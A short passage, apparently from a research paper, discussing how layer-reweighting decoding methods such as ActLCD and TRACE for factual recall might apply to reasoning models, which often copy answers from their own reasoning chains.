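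Da Silva and colleagues, Sakai and colleagues, and the ActLCD paper did not test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. TRACE was tested on Phi-4-Reasoning, but only for ranking supplied answers. When a reasoning model states its final answer, it is often copying a name or number from its own reasoning, so the prediction may settle in an early layer even if the model first had to recall the fact. Reweighting could then help only where the name or number first appears in the reasoning.
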